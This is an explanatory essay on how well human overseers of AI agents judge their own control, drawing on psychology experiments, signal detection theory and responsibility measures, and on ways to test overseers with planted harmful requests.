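The coin-toss task resembles oversight in that people who approve a request are in effect predicting that the action will do no harm. If the result carries over, an overseer whose first week goes smoothly will trust their own judgement more than one who sees just as many bad actions but meets more of them early on. This could be common, because people often start a new agent on easy jobs. Judging by the differences found online, the effect would probably be small.

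The number of good outcomes affects how much control people feel, as does their order. In a standard task from research on contingency judgement (how people judge whether one event depends on another), participants choose on each trial whether to press a button, then see whether a light comes on. Alloy and Abramson reported in 1979 that students felt more control when the light came on in 75% of trials than when it came on in 25%, even though pressing the button made no difference either way (ΔP was zero).

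Students with symptoms of depression seemed less prone to this error, which led to a theory that depressed people see their control more realistically. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested that theory in a larger preregistered study, *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, and did not find that depressed people were more realistic.

People would make this mistake if they counted only how often the light followed a press and forgot how often it came on without one. Over 20 presses, they would count about 15 lights at the higher rate and only five at the lower.

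An overseer who overestimates their control usually can't correct the mistake by comparing the outcomes of approving and rejecting requests. They may see 95 of 100 approved requests turn out well, but when they reject a request, the action doesn't run, and they rarely find out whether it would have caused harm. People who oversee a reliable agent will therefore probably feel more in control than people who oversee an unreliable one, even if neither group can tell good requests from bad.

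This would also mean that improving the agent can widen the gap between felt and real control. If 5% of an agent's requests would cause harm, even a perfect overseer can lower the chance of harm by only five percentage points. If an update cuts the harmful share to 1%, that limit falls to one point. The overseer's approvals then make less difference, but more of them end well, so the overseer may feel more in control.

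### Taking credit for someone else's choice

People can also believe that they picked an outcome when somebody else picked it for them. Magicians rely on this when they "force" a card. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, studied a trick called the Criss-Cross force, which works like this:

1. The magician puts the card they want the spectator to take on top of the deck.
2. The spectator lifts off as many cards as they like and sets them down next to the rest.
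3. The magician lays the original bottom half across the original top half.
4. After a pause, the magician lifts off the upper pile and points to the card underneath as the one the spectator cut to.

That card was on top from the start, so it's the same wherever the spectator cuts. If the magician instead stacks the piles the other way round, the card underneath depends on the cut.

Pailhès and Kuhn tried both versions with 60 people in a university cafeteria. Before looking at their card, participants rated how much control they had over it on a scale from 0 to 100. The two groups gave about the same rating, an average of 46.8. Only two of the 30 people who got the forced card worked out what had happened.

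The equal ratings are less striking than they seem. With 30 people in each group, the data fitted "no difference" only about four times better than "some difference", so the groups could still differ somewhat. People in the comparison group also had rather weak control. Their cut determined which card they got, but the cards were face down, so they couldn't aim for a particular one. When Pailhès and Kuhn asked about low ratings, participants often said they couldn't see the card or that the experimenter had told them which one to take. The ratings may partly reflect that neither group could steer the result.

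It's harder to explain away how few people noticed the trick. Pailhès and Kuhn surveyed 91 magicians, who thought it depended mainly on the pause and on distracting the spectator. But in an experiment with 90 people, only four saw through it, and removing the pause and the distraction made no difference. In a third experiment, Pailhès and Kuhn wrote numbers on the backs of the cards, so anyone who looked could see that the final card was the original top card, but only five of 30 noticed. When the experimenter skipped crossing the piles and just pointed at the old top card, still only 14 of 30 noticed.

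Pailhès and Kuhn think that people replace an unfamiliar sequence of events with the simple one they expect, in which they cut the cards and get the card they cut to. Many participants remembered the trick that way. Those who saw through it reported less control, so people's ratings depend on how they understand the situation, even when that understanding is wrong.

Something similar could happen with an agent. Suppose an overseer changes the method in an agent's plan, the new method fails, and the agent goes back to its original one. The finished report has the format the overseer expected. The card experiments suggest that many overseers would assume their change had shaped the result, even if the trace showed that the agent had dropped it. This is only an analogy, since cutting a deck takes a few seconds and no expertise. But an agent's trace is longer and less familiar than a card trick,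 which would probably make the switch back harder to notice.

### Too high when control is low, too low when it is high

In most of these experiments people had no control over the outcome, so any error in estimating their control had to be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argue that this has misled psychologists into thinking that people generally overestimate their control. They propose instead that people estimate their control imperfectly, and so overestimate it when they have little and underestimate it when they have a lot.

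*The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a test in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. For each person, clicking worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. People overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%.

A simple formula shows how imperfect information can push people's estimates in both directions:

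estimate = w × true control + (1 − w) × prior

The prior is what a person would guess without any evidence. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how far the evidence moves them from that guess towards the truth. With a prior of 50% and a w of 0.6, someone whose true control is 15% would estimate it at 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 50, or 29%.

| True control | Estimate from the formula | Error in percentage points | What people did |
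|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | +20 | Overestimated |
| 15% | 29% | +14 | Overestimated |
| 85% | 71% | −14 | Underestimated |
| 100% | 80% | −20 | Judged accurately |

The error equals (1 − w) × (prior − true control). People therefore overestimate their control whenever it is below their prior, and their estimates get closer to the truth as w approaches 1.

The formula fails at 100%, where it predicts a large underestimate but people made none, possibly because it is easy to notice when every click works. People would then rely almost entirely on the evidence, and w would rise to about 1. But people whose clicks never worked should have noticed that too, and they still overestimated their control. So a single value of w can't describe all four groups, and this account doesn't explain why perfect control is easier to recognise than none.

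The origin of the data behind this account is also in question. After Gino was accused of fabricating data in other papers, which Gino denies, some of Gino's collaborators began documenting who had handled the data in their joint work. On their website, Many Co-Authors, Moore states that Gino handled all the data files for this paper and that Moore never had access to the raw data for any of its three studies. Moore adds that a preregistered direct replication of the second study has "largely" reproduced the original results. This is reassuring about the general pattern, but the replication covers only one of the three studies and Moore's statement gives no effect sizes, so the exact size of the errors remains uncertain.

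There is reason to expect this pattern even without these data. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* describes the same pattern in people's estimates of their own performance, which tend to be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. This happens whenever estimates and performance are imperfectly correlated, because someone who did extremely well has much more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true for someone who did terribly. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* also uses imperfect information to explain why people sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate themselves.

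If the formula applies to oversight, which is an extrapolation, an overseer's estimate of their control depends on both their prior and the quality of the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an overseer prevents 10% of the harm that a perfect overseer would prevent. With a prior of 50% and a w of 0.6, they would estimate their control at 26%. If the vendor has told them that they are always in control, their prior might be 90%, and their estimate would rise to 42%. If the trace is also so hard to follow that w falls to 0.2, their estimate would rise to 74%.

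The same lack of evidence can make people underestimate their control. An overseer who could prevent 95% of the harm, but who starts with a prior of 20% and has a w of 0.2, would put their control at only 35%. Such an overseer may give up on reading prompts. *Illusions of Control*, a blog post about errors in both directions, describes a similar effect in health, where obese people's intention to diet weakened after researchers had them read that the American Medical Association had classed obesity as a disease.

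The formula leaves out how well things turn out, so its predictions differ from what the experiments with coins and lights suggest. Two overseers might have equally little control, the same prior and equally poor evidence, but one's agent succeeds 95% of the time and the other's 60%. According to the formula, both should overestimate their control by the same amount. But if frequent success makes people feel more in control, the first overseer should overestimate it by more. Someone with a lot of control over an agent that often fails anyway could underestimate that control, both for the reason in the formula and because of the failures.

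## How to measure real control and compare it with felt control

The levels of control in the last few examples were invented. Measuring a real overseer's control takes more than an ordinary activity log. The log shows which actions the overseer approved, but not which of those were harmful. If the agent is fairly reliable, there may also be too few harmful actions to learn from.

Airport security has the same problem, because bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' bags. Many airports therefore project pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons onto the images of real bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this, and it also helps identify screeners who miss too many threats. An employer can test overseers in a similar way by planting harmful requests among an agent's real ones.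 These test requests never run, even if the overseer approves them.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and d′

Suppose an overseer answers 200 approval prompts, including 10 planted prompts for harmful actions. The overseer blocks 3 of the 10 harmful actions and 8 of the 190 harmless ones. The catch rate is 3/10, or 30%, and the false alarm rate is 8/190, or 4.2%.

An overseer can raise their catch rate just by blocking more of everything. Signal detection theory separates this willingness to block from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs. In its basic form, the theory assumes that each request gives the overseer an impression of how dangerous it is. Harmful requests seem more dangerous on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the overseer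 blocks whatever seems more dangerous than some threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and smaller percentages become negative. Here z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.042) is −1.73, so d′ is about 1.2. An overseer who can't tell the two kinds of request apart has a d′ of 0, however many they block.

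Now suppose a more suspicious overseer blocks 6 of the 10 harmful actions and 32 of the 190 harmless ones. The catch rate has doubled to 60%, but the false alarm rate has risen to 17%, and d′ is still about 1.2. This overseer is no better at recognising harm, and stops three more harmful actions but also blocks 24 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the agent handles payments, but not if it renames photographs. An employer can produce this change by telling overseers to be stricter, but to raise d′, the employer would have to give them better information or more training.

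With only 10 planted actions, an overseer may well catch none or all of them, which makes d′ infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding half an event to each count. The false alarm rate also assumes that the other 190 actions were harmless, which they may not be if they came from a real agent. Someone should look at the eight that the overseer blocked, in case one was actually harmful.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the overseer

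Blocking a harmful request doesn't always prevent the harm. The agent may reach the same result by another route, or the overseer's correction to its plan may make things worse. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. To test whether an overseer improves outcomes, a company can randomly assign some tasks to the agent with its overseer and the rest to the agent alone, preferably on copies of the real files and accounts. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks otherwise alike. The difference between them in how often harm occurs is the ΔP introduced earlier.

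Harm is rare, which makes the overseer's effect hard to measure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tasks end in harm without an overseer and 14 of 1,000 with one. The overseer seems to have prevented 30% of the harm, and ΔP is −0.6 percentage points. But the 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points either way, so the data are also compatible with the overseer making no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the company would need more than 7,000 tasks in each group. A test with planted actions needs far fewer tasks because every planted action gives the overseer something to catch.

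The result also depends on what the company would do without the overseer. If it would let the agent act unchecked, the right comparison is the agent alone. If it would use an automatic filter, an overseer who prevents 30% of the harm might be worse than the filter.

A company can also ask what would have happened in a single case if the overseer had decided differently. For example, it could run a blocked action on a copy of the files. People seem to think this way when they judge others. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people simulated car journeys in which a person and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. Some journeys came in pairs that differed only in whether the car would have arrived on time if the person had chosen differently who should drive. This difference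 affected how responsible participants held the person. Their judgements of the AI depended more simply on how much it had actually contributed to the delay.

### How much of the choice comes from the overseer

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes measuring how much of a person's choice is not explained by the system's recommendation. This measure needs no information about harm. Douer and Meyer call it the person's "causal responsibility", but "contribution" is less confusing because the measure has nothing to do with blame.

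The measure relies on entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain we are about something before we see it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If an overseer approves half of all requests and rejects the other half, their next choice has an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss. If they approve 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because "approve" is usually the right guess. If they approve everything, it is zero.

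Let X be the person's choice and Y the system's recommendation. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the choice that remains once we know the recommendation, and the contribution is

H(X|Y) / H(X)

It is 0 if the person always does what the system recommends, and 1 if their choices are unrelated to its recommendations. To calculate the top half, we take the uncertainty about the pair and subtract the uncertainty about the recommendation:

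H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

For example, suppose a system labels half of all requests "safe" and half "unsafe", and the overseer goes along with 90% of the labels of each kind. The four combinations of label and choice then have these probabilities:

| | Overseer approves | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System says "safe" | 45% | 5% |
| System says "unsafe" | 5% | 45% |

The entropy of the pair, H(X,Y), is 1.47 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit, so H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits. The overseer's choices are evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit and the contribution is 0.47. An overseer who disagrees only 10% of the time contributes nearly half because entropy rises steeply when a choice stops being fully predictable. With 99% agreement, the contribution would be 0.08.

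Douer and Meyer also calculate how much an ideally rational person would contribute, given how accurate the person and the system are. That contribution falls as the system improves. In their numerical example, it drops below 20% once the system's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the person's, if both weigh the possible errors the same way. A person can therefore have the final say on every decision and still have very little to add.

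### What people contributed and what they thought they contributed

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether it was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. A light next to the rectangle showed the output of an automatic classifier, red for defective and green for intact. After each choice, the students learned whether they had been right.

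The heights overlapped a lot for half of the students, which limited their own d′ to 1, and less for the other half, whose d′ was 2.3. Every student worked with two classifiers, one that classified 69% of items correctly (d′ = 1) and one that classified 87% correctly (d′ = 2.3). They did 100 trials with each, and only the second 50 counted. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I could have similar performance without it", and Douer and Meyer combined the ratings into a score for how much the students thought they had contributed.

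| Person's d′ | System's d′ | Ideal contribution | Actual contribution | Joint d′ | Self-rated contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The less accurate students should have contributed only 12% and left the rest to the accurate classifier, but they contributed 46%. Their joint d′ was 2.0, lower than the 2.3 they would have achieved by ignoring the rectangles and copying the classifier's light.

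Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability, but the ratings only partly support this. Students in both groups could tell which classifier was better, and the less accurate students rated their own ability lower than the accurate ones did. They may have known the classifier was better than they were without realising how rarely they should overrule it.

The students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed their actual contribution. The four averages in the table come in the same order on both measures, and the correlation across the six conditions of the two experiments was 0.94. So people who worked with a better system noticed that they were contributing less. There are several reasons to be cautious about taking this as good news for overseers.

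A rating of 2.5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a contribution of 46%. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of averages before comparing them, so the match shows that the ratings rose and fell with the contributions, but not whether people overestimated or underestimated their contributions overall. The correlation also uses group averages, and individuals' ratings could be much less accurate.

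The students' ratings may also have been accurate for an indirect reason. In a statistical analysis of what linked the conditions to the ratings, the strongest link was how good the students thought the classifier was, and their actual contribution mattered less. Better classifiers did leave them with less to add in this experiment, so judging the classifier was a reasonable way to estimate their own contribution. This worked partly because they found out after every trial whether they were right. An overseer who gets no such feedback and relies on the vendor's description of the agent could make the same kind of estimate and be badly wrong.

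The less accurate students' contribution also made the results worse. They could have been right about how much they influenced the decisions and still wrong to think their influence was useful.

The second experiment had 30 students, all with a d′ of 1, and two classifiers that were equally good at telling items apart (a d′ of 2.3). One used a sensible threshold. The other was set to miss almost no defects, and showed a red light for 99.6% of defective items but also for 65% of intact ones. With the sensible classifier, the students contributed 43%, close to the 46% in the first experiment and again far above the ideal of 12%. With the oversensitive one, they contributed 85%, against an ideal of 73%. Its red lights were right only about half the time, so the students had to do more of the work themselves, and their ratings of their own contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2. An agent that flags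 nearly everything as risky might similarly leave more of the judgement to its overseer, as long as the overseer still reads the flags.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) describes a later experiment in which 30 students did the same task while another student sat behind each of them and watched. The students doing the task had a d′ of 1, and with the accurate classifier they contributed 49%, much as before. They rated their contribution at 4.5 with the poor classifier and 2.5 with the accurate one. The students watching rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, a smaller difference. If managers are like these onlookers, they will be slow to notice that a better agent has left its overseer with less to do.

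### Zero contribution in a cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to a real workplace, a dairy in Israel with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and indicates that a full container is empty, and flushing that container ruins the milk.

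Operators estimate that they correctly remember whether a container has milk in it 90% of the time. But the alerts are right 99.975% of the time, so when an alert indicates that a container is empty and the operator thinks it is full, there is still a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Checking means climbing a ladder and costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full container costs about 5,040. When the operator doubts an alert, the expected cost of a needless check is therefore about 748 shekels, compared with about 11 for flushing without checking. The best policy is to obey every alert, and an operator who does so contributes nothing.

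Douer and colleagues then described a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator said the operator in the case had acted more or less correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held that operator fully responsible. Only one person in each role answered, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal.

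The managers may also have been partly right. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and the real supervisor objected that the operator could have called to ask. The calculation allowed only two choices, flushing the container or spending 15 minutes checking it. For an operator with doubts, any check costing less than about 11 shekels would have been worthwhile, and a phone call might have cost less than that. A contribution of zero means the person had nothing to add given the options in the model, and a quicker way to check could have changed that. Overseers of agents are in a similar position if they can only approve a request without checking it or spend 15 minutes investigating it.

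### Why contribution isn't control over harm

The contribution measure scores random and informed disagreement the same. Suppose a system labels 90% of requests correctly, with its errors split evenly between the two labels. An expert overseer reverses exactly the 10% that are wrong, so every final decision is right. Another overseer reverses 10% of the labels at random. Most of the reversed labels were correct, so only 82% of the final decisions are right, which is worse than the system alone. Both overseers agree with the system 90% of the time and score 0.47, while someone who ignored the labels and tossed a coin would score 1.

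A low score is more informative than a high one. If an overseer's choices add almost nothing to the system's recommendations, the overseer can't be correcting many of its mistakes. A high score shows only that the choices are the overseer's own, so a researcher still needs d′ or a comparison of outcomes to tell whether those choices help.

The measure is also awkward to apply to approval prompts. An agent that asks for permission in effect always recommends "approve". A recommendation that never varies can't explain any of the variation in the overseer's choices, so in the simple version of the measure, an overseer who rejects even one request in a thousand scores 1. If the overseer approves everything, their choices have zero entropy and the score is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The measure makes more sense if the agent or a separate monitor attaches a risk label to each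 request.

It also describes an average over many decisions and assumes the person behaves the same way throughout, without learning or getting tired. For single events, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other scores. One compares how much the person's beliefs depended on their own information with how much they depended on the system's. The other measures how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew, and falls from 1 for the best available action towards 0 as the action gets worse. This second score would be lower for most random disagreement, but to calculate it an investigator has to know what information the person had and how much each possible outcome was worth to them.

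### Putting felt and real control on one scale

Rating scales don't use the same units as any of these measures, so a researcher can't subtract one from the other. A simple solution is to ask for a prediction in the units of the catch rate. Before the test, the researcher asks the overseer: "If this agent asked for permission to take 100 harmful actions, how many would you stop?" If the overseer answers 70 and then catches 3 of 10 planted actions, the gap is

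predicted catch rate − observed catch rate = 70 − 30 = +40 percentage points

A positive gap means the overseer overestimated their control, and a negative gap means they underestimated it. The researcher should also ask the overseer to predict how many of 100 harmless actions they would block, since overseers could make their first prediction come true by rejecting nearly everything.

One overall gap can hide a lot, so it helps to ask about different kinds of request separately. These numbers are invented:

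| Kind of request | Predicted catch rate | Observed catch rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Sending messages | 70% | 40% | +30 |
| Installing software | 60% | 90% | −30 |

On average, this overseer predicts they will catch 70% and does catch 70%, but they are poorly calibrated. They would probably check software installations more carefully than they need to and let too many bad messages through.

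Asking overseers to predict how many harmful actions they will catch measures only part of felt control. An overseer might expect to catch 30% and still feel in charge, because nothing happens until they click. Researchers who want to measure that feeling should also ask overseers to rate how in control they feel. Asking for the prediction might also make overseers more alert, by reminding them that some requests are harmful. To check for this, researchers can ask a random half of the overseers for a prediction and see whether their catch rate differs from that of the rest.

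### How many planted actions a test needs

Catching 3 of 10 planted actions gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 60% for the true catch rate. The overseer who predicted 70% was probably too optimistic, but one who predicted 50% might have been right. A test needs about 80 planted actions to measure a catch rate of around 30% to within 10 points either way.

Small tests can also make well-calibrated people look badly calibrated. Suppose many overseers each catch half of all harmful actions on average, and all of them predict 50%. If each is tested on 10 planted harmful actions, about a third will score at least 20 percentage points above or below their prediction by chance. Those who caught few will seem overconfident, and those who caught many will seem underconfident.

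Testing many people once each can give a precise average for the group, but it can't show which overseers are good, or whether those who feel most in control catch the most problems.

### Whether the test resembles the job

Planted actions have to look like something the agent would do. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that the fake weapons in airport images sometimes look unrealistic, because of visual flaws or implausible situations. Screeners could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. An overseer might similarly learn that test requests always mention an unfamiliar folder, and would then catch a larger share of tests than of real attacks. Overseers who recognise a request as a test might also approve it because they know it won't run. Testers can also plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of.

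People who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, or less carefully because nothing of theirs is at risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which the 1,053 paid testers knew that someone was evaluating them and weren't working on their own code. Airports reduce this problem by testing screeners during their normal work, when any bag might contain a fake threat. Employers could do the same with overseers, who would know that tests happen but not when.

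The share of harmful actions also matters, because in signal detection theory an ideal overseer's threshold for blocking depends on how common harm is and on the penalty for each kind of mistake. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, 40% of the items were defective, and participants earned one point for a correct choice, lost one for a false alarm and lost two for a miss. With the same payoffs and 40% of requests harmful, an ideal overseer with a d′ of 1.2 would catch 73% of the harmful requests and block 27% of the harmless ones. If only 5% were harmful, the ideal overseer would catch about 6% of them and block 0.3% of the harmless ones. The overseer's ability is the same in both cases, but blocking is rarely worthwhile when nearly every request is harmless. A higher penalty for misses would raise both catch rates, but the rate would still be lower when harm is rarer.

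A test packed with harmful actions will therefore tend to overstate how many an overseer catches in ordinary work. It may also make an overconfident prediction look accurate. The value of d′ should be distorted less because it allows for changes in the threshold, but it will still fall if people stop reading the prompts. To keep harmful requests at 1%, an employer would have to spread 80 planted actions over 8,000 prompts. An overseer who answers 100 prompts a day would need about four months to finish, and the vendor may well have updated the agent by then.

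## What happens to felt control when a machine does the work

People usually feel less in control when a machine takes over part of a task. Psychologists have found this with autopilots, robot arms and computer partners, mostly using tasks much simpler than overseeing an AI agent. They have also found exceptions, in which people felt at least as much in control as before while the machine did most of the work. An overseer in that position could lose most of their control without noticing.

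### Handing over a task one step at a time

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory supervise a simulated flight. None had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. When another aircraft blocked the route, avoiding it took three steps, and the autopilot took over more of them in each setting:

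| Setting | Chooses a new heading | Dials it in | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| 3 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| 4 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay between the button press and the message. In the fully automatic setting, they estimated the delay between a light that marked the start of the manoeuvre and the message. At the end of each setting, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres.

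With each step the autopilot took over, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. Binding and ratings often diverge, but here they changed together, and the correlation between estimated delay and rating within each person averaged −0.84. Each person's correlation is based on four settings, so it mostly shows that both measures changed in the same order.

Setting 3 is close to an approval prompt, because the machine decides what to do and the person presses a button to allow it. In settings 1 to 3, the aircraft didn't turn until someone pressed the button, so people had the same control over whether it turned. They had lost control over where it turned, and they felt the difference. The settings also differed in how busy people were just before the press, which could affect their sense of time. Automation made no significant difference to estimates of the shortest delay (750 ms).

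Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, found a similar pattern of binding in a simpler online task with 180 people. Some pressed a key to sound a tone whenever they liked, some pressed it after an alert from the computer, and for the rest the computer triggered the tone. Participants then reproduced the delay before the tone. On average, their reproductions were 29 ms too short when they chose when to press, 31 ms too long after an alert, and 84 ms too long when the computer acted. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of the estimates, which was around 400 ms.

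Participants also had to keep either two or eight letters in mind. Remembering eight letters instead of two affected only people who responded to an alert, whose average error rose from 2 to 61 ms. If binding reflects the feeling of agency, people who act at a machine's request feel less agency when they are also thinking about something else. Overseers who answer approval prompts in the middle of other work are presumably distracted in this way.

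Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, varied only how a process began. Forty-three students earned money by inflating balloons on a screen. Each balloon inflated automatically, ten times a second, until it burst and the student lost the money, or until the student stopped it by pressing the space bar. After each balloon, students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had felt in control of the inflation:

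| How the inflation began | Average rating |
|---|---|
| By itself, at a random moment | 3.77 |
| The student pressed a key that the computer named, within two seconds of a cue | 4.10 |
| The student pressed a key that the computer named, whenever they liked | 4.58 |
| The student pressed any key, whenever they liked | 5.12 |

The students' earnings depended on when they stopped the inflation, which they could decide in all four conditions. Their control over the money therefore stayed the same, while their felt control varied by more than a point. They may still have answered accurately, because the question was about the inflation, which includes its start.

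Even freely choosing a key raised the ratings by about half a point, although all the keys did the same thing. In the lottery experiments described earlier, choosing among identical options didn't make people expect to win more often. The two results are compatible if choosing makes an action feel more like one's own without making people more optimistic about the outcome. In line with this, the students didn't let balloons grow significantly larger when they had chosen the key.

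Participants did become slightly more cautious when the balloon began inflating by itself. On balloons that didn't burst, they stopped after 20.5 pumps on average, compared with 21.2 when they had pressed a key on cue. Chen and Zhang think the lower felt control caused the caution. Their analysis can't establish this, because they measured felt control without varying it separately, and an unexpected start could have affected both felt control and caution. If they are right, overseers who feel less in control might stop an agent sooner.

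### When help makes people feel more in control

Ratings followed a very different course in the experiments by Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Without telling them, the computer shrank the distance between the cursor and the centre:

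error on screen = (1 − level of automation) × error from the joystick alone

If the joystick alone would have put the cursor 30 mm right of centre, the cursor appeared about 20 mm right of centre at 33% automation and 3 mm at 90%. Under full automation it stayed at the centre whatever the person did.

People rated their control higher at 33% automation than without help. At 66%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those without help. Their ratings were lower only at 95% and 100%. At 90%, the joystick had, by the formula, a tenth of its normal influence on the cursor, yet people reported no clear loss of control.

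Ueda and colleagues also tried obstructive automation, which made the errors larger. When it made them 66% larger, each joystick movement had 1.66 times its normal effect on the cursor, but people rated their control lower than they did without interference. Those ratings did not differ significantly from ratings under full automation, where the joystick had no effect. People seem to have based their ratings largely on how well the cursor tracked the bar.

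This may explain why the results differ from those of Berberian and colleagues. The joystick users were moving the cursor all the time and didn't know about the help, so they could credit themselves with the improvement. The people supervising the autopilot could see that it had chosen the heading. Berberian and colleagues also don't report how often manoeuvres succeeded in each setting, so their participants may have had no improvement to take credit for.

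Other experiments with continuous control support this explanation. Ueda and colleagues describe one by Wen and colleagues in which people steered a dot towards a goal, and the computer ignored any keypress that would have moved it away. People felt more in control with this help than when every keypress took effect. Ignorance of the help can't fully explain this, because a later experiment found the same result when people knew about it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 review of research on how people interact with artificial agents, also reports that agency ratings follow performance even when people know that outside factors largely determined it.

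Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, got a less favourable result. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object, and the system blended their command with its own:

direction of movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The setting α ranged from 0, where the person steered alone, to 1, where the robot did all the steering. At every setting, the joystick controlled the arm's speed, and the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, so people could always stop it. They knew that the robot might be helping, but not how much. As α rose, the arm took a shorter path to the object and people felt less in control of the arm. Across all trials, felt control was higher when the path was longer and less efficient, with a correlation of 0.52.

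Raising α both shortened the path and took steering away from the person, so this correlation doesn't mean that better performance reduces felt control. The loss of steering would produce the correlation even if better performance by itself made people feel more in control. But the experiment shows that better performance isn't always enough to make up for the loss of steering.

The difference may lie in how obviously the help overrides the person. Someone who pushes a joystick left and sees the arm go forward can tell that something else is steering. Collier and colleagues found that the angle between the person's command and the arm's movement tended to be larger when felt control was low. A cursor that lands slightly closer to the centre than it should is much harder to notice. Ueda and colleagues explain that their ratings may have fallen at 95% automation because the mismatch became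 too large to overlook. Testing this would require varying how much the help improves the result separately from how visibly it overrides the person.

If this explanation is right, programmers could feel fully in control when a tool completes code as they type, because the result is close to what they were already writing. Someone overseeing an agent that works alone for an hour makes no movements to match to the result, so their position is closer to that of the people supervising the autopilot.

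People don't necessarily want the setting in which they feel most in control. Collier and colleagues later gave the same participants a dial for α. In 54% of trials the average setting was at or near one half, and in 20% it was near 1. People steered entirely by themselves in only 5% of trials. But the dial started at one half, so many may have left it there.

A machine can also help by informing people instead of acting for them. In another experiment by Chen and Zhang, with 51 students, a warning flashed when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. It appeared for 80%, 50% or 20% of balloons, and students knew the percentage beforehand. Their control ratings averaged 3.91, 3.72 and 3.46. With the most reliable warnings, they let surviving balloons grow larger, to 37.4 pumps rather than 32.5, without bursting significantly more balloons. The warnings probably gave them more real control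 over their earnings, in which case felt and real control rose together.

However, Chen and Zhang cite an experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues in which people felt more agency with a less reliable system. That system gave more false alarms, whereas Chen and Zhang's less reliable system missed more dangers. They suggest that false alarms force people to check for themselves. Similarly, Douer and Meyer's quality inspectors did more of the work, and felt that they did, when the classifier marked most of the intact items as defective.

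### A partner that may step in

People can also feel less in control when the machine does nothing, as long as they believe it could act. Le and colleagues tested this with the growing circle described earlier. Participants lost fewer points the later they stopped the circle, but lost the maximum if it turned red before they stopped it. They worked alone in some blocks and in others with "Bobby", an artificial partner with a smiling avatar that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that acted on 30% of trials, when the circle was close to its full size.

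Le and colleagues recruited 142 people for the first experiment and analysed data from 123. In the second, they analysed data from 102 and added blocks in which Bobby only watched. The binding scores cover only trials in which participants stopped the circle themselves. A lower score means stronger binding.

| | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rating, experiment 1 (1 to 100) | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
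| Control rating, experiment 2 (1 to 100) | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
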